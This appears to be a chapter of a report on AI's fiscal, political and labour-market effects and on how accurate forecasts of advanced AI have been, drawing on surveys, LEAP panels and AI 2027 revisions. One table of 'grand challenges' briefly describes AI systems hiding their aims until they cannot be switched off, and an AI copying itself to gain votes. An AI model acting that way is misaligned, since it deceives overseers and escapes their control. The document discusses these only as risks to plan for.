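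Dynan and colleagues work through four scenarios for the next thirty years, without saying how likely any of them is. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. That projection already includes a small boost from AI, of 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. The scenarios add more:

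| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | Richest fifth | 126% |
| Many jobs disappear for good | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |
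| The same, but workers in the richest fifth share the gains | 1 point | Richest fifth | 81% |

AI reduces the debt in every row, so fears that it will bankrupt the government look exaggerated, at least if the change is this slow. But when all the income goes to capital, doubling the extra growth doesn't reduce the debt any further. Dynan and colleagues estimate that owners would pay about 15% tax on that income, after allowing for light taxes on new equipment, delayed taxes on capital gains and some evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% on all their income.

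In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement in the debt come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, so pensioners would fall further and further behind workers. Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly in line with GDP. If it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear.

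So AI would probably give the government more room in its budget but make the argument over how to use it nastier. That doesn't fit Turchin's picture of a state running out of money, or that of an oil state, which usually owns its oil. The American government would first have to tax AI profits more heavily or buy a stake in the companies, and those companies would have plenty of money for lobbying.

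These calculations assume a moderate pace. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP rises by a similar amount in under four years and unemployment is far higher, so thirty-year debt projections are not a useful guide to it. Even in that scenario, workers receive 45% of national income in 2030. Governments could therefore do without workers' taxes only in later decades, though they could have automated police sooner.

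### Many hard decisions at once

AI's inventions could also make politics turbulent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that could arrive close together if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade or so. The table gives an example of each challenge and a reason it may be a mistake to wait before addressing it.

| Challenge | Example | Why it may not wait |
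|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems hide their aims until people can't switch them off | It could happen before there is trustworthy AI to help |
| Destructive weapons | A killer drone the size of an insect for every person on Earth, all stored in one large hangar | Attackers may be ready before defenders |
| Concentrated power | A leader builds a robot army that never disobeys | Whoever seizes power also controls the later AI |
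| Locked-in values | A regime hands its ideology to AI officials that never change their minds | It may be impossible to reverse |
| Digital minds | An AI with legal rights makes a million copies of itself, and each copy wants a vote | Early laws set precedents |
| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's resources | Countries may sign major new agreements by about 2027 |
| Reckless competition | Countries that skip safety checks grow faster than the rest | Rules are easier to agree on before anyone is ahead |
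| Public reasoning | Anyone can order persuasive falsehoods for a particular audience | AI may be able to mislead people before it can help to govern misleading AI |

One argument for working only on AI safety for now is that if superhuman AI turns out hostile, the other problems won't matter, and if it turns out helpful, it can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point in searching for drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it a thousand times faster, and molecular manufacturing will probably come late enough to leave until AI can help.

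But waiting for more advanced AI to help fails when the problem arrives first. Someone could use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and the superhuman AI that arrives later would then belong to that person. Waiting also fails when the solution takes years regardless of the technology. Negotiating a treaty and replacing a bad leader are slow because they involve people.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each expect AI to make the winner of their race extremely rich. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of that wealth to a 20% chance of all of it, since 20% would already buy nearly everything they want. They could agree now to share it, but once one country has won, it will have no reason to agree.

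The reasoning about timing is good and would hold for any fast technological change. The list of problems is much more speculative, because it describes how each could arise but mostly leaves open how likely that is. Facing them all at once also depends on the inventions arriving within a decade. If the same inventions took fifty years, governments would face many of these problems one at a time, as they did with nuclear weapons and the internet.

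### Can institutions keep up?

Nobody has a good measure of how fast institutions respond, but a few deadlines that fell in 2026 give some idea.

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay them, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

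Regulation of autonomous weapons has moved even more slowly. Governments began discussing them at the United Nations in 2014. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the head of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026, but that year is nearly over and there is no treaty.

The third case is about displaced workers. The American programme that offered wage insurance and retraining to people who lost their jobs to trade has lapsed, and nobody laid off after 30 June 2022 can claim. In July 2026, Dynan and colleagues discussed wage insurance as something Congress might set up in response to AI.

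For comparison, the doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated happened within about a year.

Institutions can move quickly when everyone recognizes an emergency at the same time. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over the pandemic. AI may never produce such a moment, because each step looks modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for action, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

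AI could also make institutions better at their jobs. In one experiment, a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months, though such a tool could also persuade people of false things. Other uses are still only ideas. AI negotiators could look at both sides' secrets, find a deal and then delete everything except the terms. AI inspectors could check that a country is keeping a treaty without revealing its other secrets.

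Wealth might help as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that richer societies spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and are more likely to become democratic. These are correlations, and at least the last one is unreliable as a prediction. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues allowed for lasting differences between countries and found that faster income growth did not make countries more democratic. Wealth may help even less if almost all of it goes to the owners of capital.

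The tools also have to reach the people who make the decisions. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can fix that with new procurement rules and secure systems, but both take time.

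## When advanced AI is expected, and how accurate such forecasts have been

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from next year to the 22nd century. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in what people mean by advanced AI and how surveys word the question. Such forecasts have a poor reputation, which is partly deserved. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

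### Fifty years of asking researchers

Other researchers were more cautious. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, their most common guess was that machines were more than fifty years from adult human intelligence. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

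Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected these older polls and ran a larger one in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked when the chance of having it would reach 50%. The median answer was 2040. (The mean was 2081, because people can name a date centuries away but not one in the past.)

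The sample was odd because 115 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised. These included 72 from two meetings on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees mostly believed in the project. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and their median forecast was 2050.

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, chose its respondents more carefully. It wrote to everyone who had recently published at the leading machine-learning conferences, and got 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It also used a much stricter definition, which required machines to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers.

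In 2016, the median forecast date for advanced AI was 2061. In the 2023 round it was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 median in the previous round, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
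|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |

The date hardly moved for six years, then jumped. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the last two rounds. Müller and Bostrom warned that such predictions tend to land about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. The first and last rows fit that pattern suspiciously well, though the middle two don't.

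As of early 2026, the 2023 round was the most recent large survey of researchers. Its respondents answered before there were reasoning models or AI agents that can write software for hours at a time. If AI Impacts asked them again today, they would probably give an earlier date, but it is unclear how much earlier.

### Tasks or occupations?

AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. In 2022 it had been 2164.

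This makes little sense. Since occupations are made up of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. If anything, machines should beat people at every occupation first, because some tasks don't belong to any job.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating all labour takes economic deployment as well as capability. This could explain the gap if respondents ignored AI Impacts' instruction to both groups to consider feasibility and not adoption. More likely, the gap comes from what respondents had just been thinking about. Those asked about all occupations had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines took over. "Every task" is abstract by comparison, and probably brings to mind the sort of thing that computers already do.

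A survey can ask for the year in which the chance of advanced AI reaches 50%, or for the chance that it arrives within a given number of years. Even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same, this kind of difference in framing can shift the median forecast by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the release of ChatGPT did.

(Timelines aren't the worst case. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs forecasting tournaments, published two answers to a question about human extinction by 2100. People who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%. People who answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million.)

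There is no good way to get a single date from these surveys, and averaging 2047 with 2116 would produce a date that reflects neither result. The change over time is more informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the two dates moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively, and the wording of the questions can't explain the shift because it stayed the same.

### The LEAP panel

The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement, describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, and a sample of the public. The panel gets new questions every month,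 and the institute can later check the answers to most of them, which AI Impacts can't do with a date like 2116.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which LEAP panelists made between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a product on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the worker. To settle disputes over whether such a product exists, the institute asked for the probability that most LEAP panelists will agree that it does.

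The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, supposing it does, a median date of 2050. The second number is a conditional forecast, and quoting it alone makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough overall chances:

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
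| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate combines medians from two questions, so it may not match any particular expert's view. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

This is an easier target than advanced AI as defined for the transition. It leaves out physical work such as plumbing and nursing, and a machine that costs five times as much as an accountant won't replace many accountants. But running costs have been falling quickly, so the price condition might not be an obstacle for long. The panelists also think serious harm could come before AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

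Experts disagree a great deal, and their professions explain little of the disagreement, even though economists have a reputation for scepticism and AI company staff for enthusiasm. When the institute compared the professions in pairs, question by question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

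In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years, possibly the lower end. Heads of AI companies see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also raise money on the strength of such predictions.

Forecasts on forecasting websites are closer to those of the companies than to those of the experts. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the central estimates of prediction markets were in the 2030s. Metaculus, a site where anyone can make forecasts, has a well-known question about when a single system will be able to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve hard programming problems and assemble a model car. Forecasts on the site, including the robotics requirement, went from about fifty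 years away to about five.

### Electricity or the printing press?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive don't show how much it will matter, so LEAP also asks panelists to place AI on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for those of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for the rise of humans. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels that AI might have reached by 2040.

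The institute put this question to the panel in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Here are the experts' average answers:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a technology of the century | 63% | 70% |
| At least a technology of the millennium | 32% | 35% |

The two columns don't cover exactly the same people. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' favourite answer changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026. The share of experts whose top choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

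The shift was clearly in one direction, but modest. About three-quarters of the panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic and the autumn's results in mathematics.

AI could be the "technology of the century" without making the century turbulent, since electricity took about thirty years to produce its benefits. But the question is about 2040, less than twenty years after ChatGPT's release. If AI matters as much as electricity by then, it will have become that important considerably faster than electricity did.

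### A percentage that was not a probability

LEAP's first round included a more direct question, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030. The rapid scenario included cures for cancer and Pulitzer-worthy novels. The institute presented the answers wrongly, reporting that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The panelists had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They had not estimated the probability of any scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised this problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

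An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway, can reasonably answer 23%. So can an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and that everyone will recognise it if it happens, although their expectations are very different. Beliefs about how the panel will judge progress also distort the answer. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

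Nobody knows how many panelists noticed. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question.

The institute corrected its wording, and the report now gives the 23% as a predicted share of panelists. The institute had a decent reason for the odd design, since a prediction about a vote in 2030 can be scored even if people never agree on whether progress was rapid. The error affected one of 18 questions and did not affect the comparison with electricity.

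Bouchard also complained that somebody who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, because even in the slow scenario AI can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots can unload a dishwasher. The correction doesn't fix this. A LEAP report author replied that "best matching" also covers slower worlds, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The 2026 question on AGI avoids the main mistake, because panelists gave an actual probability that a majority will agree AGI has arrived. But their answers still combine when they expect AGI to arrive with how long they expect agreement to take. For example, an expert who thinks AGI will come in 2040 and that her colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045.

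### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of early arrival is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI takes over AI research during 2027 and what happens next. Daniel Kokotajlo had previously worked at OpenAI, and his group is now called the AI Futures Project.

Readers often took 2027 for the predicted date. It was the single year the group thought most likely, but their median estimates were later. The most likely year and the median differ because advanced AI can't arrive in the past but could take decades, so the probability distribution has a long tail toward later years.

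In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding was now expected in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

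The next update explains where such dates come from. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the speed-up, then *u* − 1 is the part that AI adds, and they assume that this part doubles at regular intervals *D*. The time until the speed-up reaches the automated coder's level, *U*, is then

*t* = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

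Kokotajlo's guesses in August were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Other plausible inputs give quite different answers:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
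| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 times (Anthropic employees' estimate in April) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 times (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |

The earliest and latest dates in the table are twenty months apart, and every row assumes a steady exponential trend. The group's full model has 33 parameters, and its forecasts can shift far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that in an earlier version, changing only the parameter for whether progress on long tasks speeds up over time could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its alternative model uses eight parameters and predicts near-total automation of AI research around 2032.

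METR's report on Anthropic came out in November. AI's estimated share of the doubling in pace was 80%, which on a proportional scale means that AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

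They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

A forecaster whose model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance should suspect the model, but also the report of the outcome, given METR's wide range and Anthropic's redactions. The group's simulations are also very sensitive to the new number. When the group kept only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027, two months away. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later again, because growth then looks less steep.

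Others who worry about the same risks are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and complains that people who needed METR to tell them this hadn't been paying attention. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even most people who fear AI takeover think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than months.

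Forecasts ought to move when evidence arrives, so the swings aren't a sign of bad faith. But this group's dates moved later by a couple of years and back again within about twelve months, so the next revision could easily be a year or two in either direction. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. A pause, a war over chips or a financial crash would make the dates later even if the model is perfect.

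### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, so the best alternative is to check forecasts about steps along the way. The largest such test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months debating each other's predictions and finished on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

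In 2025 the institute compared their answers with events. For four questions on AI, it worked out what probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
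| Top score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI milestones all came sooner than the forecasters expected, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were the least accurate. The experts' median date for the Olympiad medal was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

The tournament also shows where the error came from. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar compares participants' forecasts of the inputs to AI development with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, against Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91%. They expected better algorithms to make training 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, while the usual estimate is about three times. Given these expectations, it was reasonable to predict a low score on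 mathematics problems.

That also means the four misses are closer to one miss than to four separate ones, because all four scores depend on companies training bigger language models in better ways. A forecaster who didn't foresee that would get all four wrong.

A group that did see it coming has a better record. At the end of 2024, 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat workers at every task by 2030, forecast AI progress for the following year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

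| | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% to 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% to 24% | 40% | 41% |
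| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Two starting scores are ranges because OpenAI announced a much better model while the survey was open.)

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, with one clear underestimate and one mild overestimate. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so accuracy on next year's test scores is little help in judging who is right about the arrival date. Ege Erdil, for instance, has expected test scores to rise quickly but argued that human-level AI is decades away, because he doubts that the tests measure what matters.

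Results are starting to come in for LEAP's own forecasts. In April 2026, its panelists estimated the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

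In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the solution of each of these problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI in November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey.

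By the usual scoring this was a good forecast, since the experts thought a solution by the end of 2040 more likely than not, and it happened. But it came surprisingly early. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would mean just under 6% a year, or about 7% by November 2026. That figure would be 12% or more for the most optimistic quarter of experts, who gave at least 81% by 2040, and 3% or less for the most pessimistic quarter, who gave at most 30%. The experts' actual probabilities for November 2026 were probably lower, since most of them presumably expected AI to get better at mathematics and so thought a solution more likely in later years.

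Events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen, so one of them happening doesn't by itself discredit the forecast. But only 23% of the same experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI had declared even the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, about four years before that date.

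The most publicized predictions have erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five by September and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad medal. Five predictions chosen for their publicity are a very poor sample, and Amodei's looks more premature than wrong. Still, whether AI progress has beaten the forecasts depends on whose forecasts one reads.

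### What the record implies

Older technology forecasts suggest a reason for these errors. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that about 80% of their forecasts in computing and communications had come true, against fewer than half in every other field. Computing had steady trends that forecasters could extend. The 2022 superforecasters also had such a trend but expected it to slow, while the 2024 group mostly expected it to continue.

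In 2022, experts expected AI to take eight years to win the Olympiad medal, but it took three. If LEAP's 24-year forecast for AGI were too long by the same proportion, AGI would arrive in nine years, in 2035 instead of 2050.

That calculation is not a forecast, and there are reasons to think it overcorrects. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so companies can train models in these fields almost without limit. But AGI as LEAP defines it requires AI to do every office occupation, including the parts that nobody can grade automatically, so its date depends on the last occupation AI masters. The panelists have also watched AI beat expectations for several years, and their 2050 estimate presumably already allows for some of that. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Longterm Forecasts* describes earlier studies in which technology forecasts of more than ten years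 were less accurate than shorter ones, so a good record over one year doesn't carry over to twenty-five.

Even so, forecasters with good credentials have mostly underestimated AI capabilities, and taking the LEAP median at face value ignores that. A median in the 2040s, or somewhat earlier, seems easier to defend than one in the late 2050s. Any serious plan should allow for a substantial chance that advanced AI arrives before 2035.

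None of this shows that economists' forecasts of growth and unemployment are also too slow. Growth and unemployment depend on adoption, prices, laws and what customers want, and the evidence on how well people forecast these is thinner and mixed. The 421 forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half but overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

The clearest warning about AI forecasts is a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. AI did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also do a lot of other work. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction among its four misses.

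The two kinds of error might even cancel out. If one of the tournament's participants had been told in October 2022 that within about four years AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis and finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, they would probably have predicted an American unemployment rate well above 4.0% at that point. Someone who expected the technology to advance too slowly and its effects to arrive too quickly could therefore have predicted unemployment about right.

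## What economists and forecasters expect for growth and work

Forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of the economy usually come from different people, which makes it hard to see how one leads to the other. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and thirteen colleagues asked the same people for both. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, along with members of the public. Most of the experts expected large advances in AI by 2030, and they expected the American economy to keep growing at about 2.5% a year.

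### Who took part

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. The final sample has 121 experts who met the entry criteria: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes. Of the 54 superforecasters invited, 38 took part.

The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, and 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the invited group. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to experienced economists and North Americans. This didn't change the overall growth forecast, but it lowered two forecasts that assume rapid AI progress: growth in the late 2040s fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, and labor force participation in 2050 fell from 58% to 55%. These are two of the study's best-known results, and they depend partly on a few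 people, since the most heavily weighted economist accounts for 6% of the total weight. Weighting also can't correct for any difference between economists who will spend eight hours forecasting AI and those who won't.

### Three versions of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely solves hard research problems, and it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that would take a person up to five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can beat it, and it runs companies as well as a very competent chief executive. A robot can enter any home in the world, make the local hot drink, wash the dishes and fix the plumbing, faster and more reliably than most people.

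The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not businesses use it. A capability counts only if AI can perform it reliably and at no greater cost than a human professional. The rapid scenario comes close to advanced AI.

These are the average probabilities each group gave:

| Scenario | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
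| Moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |

Strictly, each number is the chance that an expert panel would pick that scenario more often than the other two. This wording avoids the mistake in LEAP's first round, where a predicted share of votes was treated as a probability. But the survey also told respondents that LEAP's experts had predicted vote shares of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%. This may have influenced the economists, whose 47.4% for moderate progress is very close to LEAP's 47.9%.

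### The forecasts

Respondents first forecast each outcome overall, taking into account their uncertainty about AI, and then under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts. Growth for 2030 is the yearly average from 2025 to 2029, and growth for 2050 is the yearly average from 2045 to 2049.

| | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP growth per year** | | | | |
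| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| **Labour force participation** | | | | |
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| **Wealth held by the richest tenth** | | | | |
| Economists | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

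Even the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario have precedents in the United States. Growth last averaged more than 3.5% a year over a decade in 1992 to 2001, labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth.

Economists expect more displaced workers to leave the labour force than to become unemployed. They forecast unemployment of 5% in 2050 overall and 6% after rapid AI progress, compared with the 8% that AI experts forecast after rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour force participation to fall by 7 points from its early 2026 level of 62%. In the slow scenario they expect it to fall by 2.8 points, which Karger and colleagues attribute to ageing and other causes unrelated to AI. Karger and colleagues apply the remaining 4.2 points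 to about 270 million adults, which gives 11 million people, and round this to 10 million lost jobs.

That estimate may be too low. The Congressional Budget Office, which also allows for ageing, expects participation to stay at about 62% until 2050. If that projection is right, AI accounts for nearly all of the 7 points, or about 19 million people.

Economists expect rapid AI progress to raise the typical household's income by a much smaller percentage than it raises total output. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates from their growth rates that rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 worth $54.7 trillion, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. They expect the median household's income to be only 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. They also expect the labour share to fall from about 55% to 45%.

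The surveyed economists have an odd view of which jobs will shrink. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect manufacturing, construction and mining to employ 8% of the labour force in 2050, down from 13%, while information, finance and business services stay at about 20%. In Korinek and colleagues' model, by contrast, all the displacement is in office work. When economists ranked occupations by expected job growth to 2030, their rankings were unrelated to a standard measure of exposure to language models. The samples for that question were small, but some respondents may have been extrapolating from the effects of industrial robots.

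### What the medians hide

Each respondent also gave a low and a high forecast, with a 10% chance of an outcome beyond either end. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist's range for 2050 is 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation.

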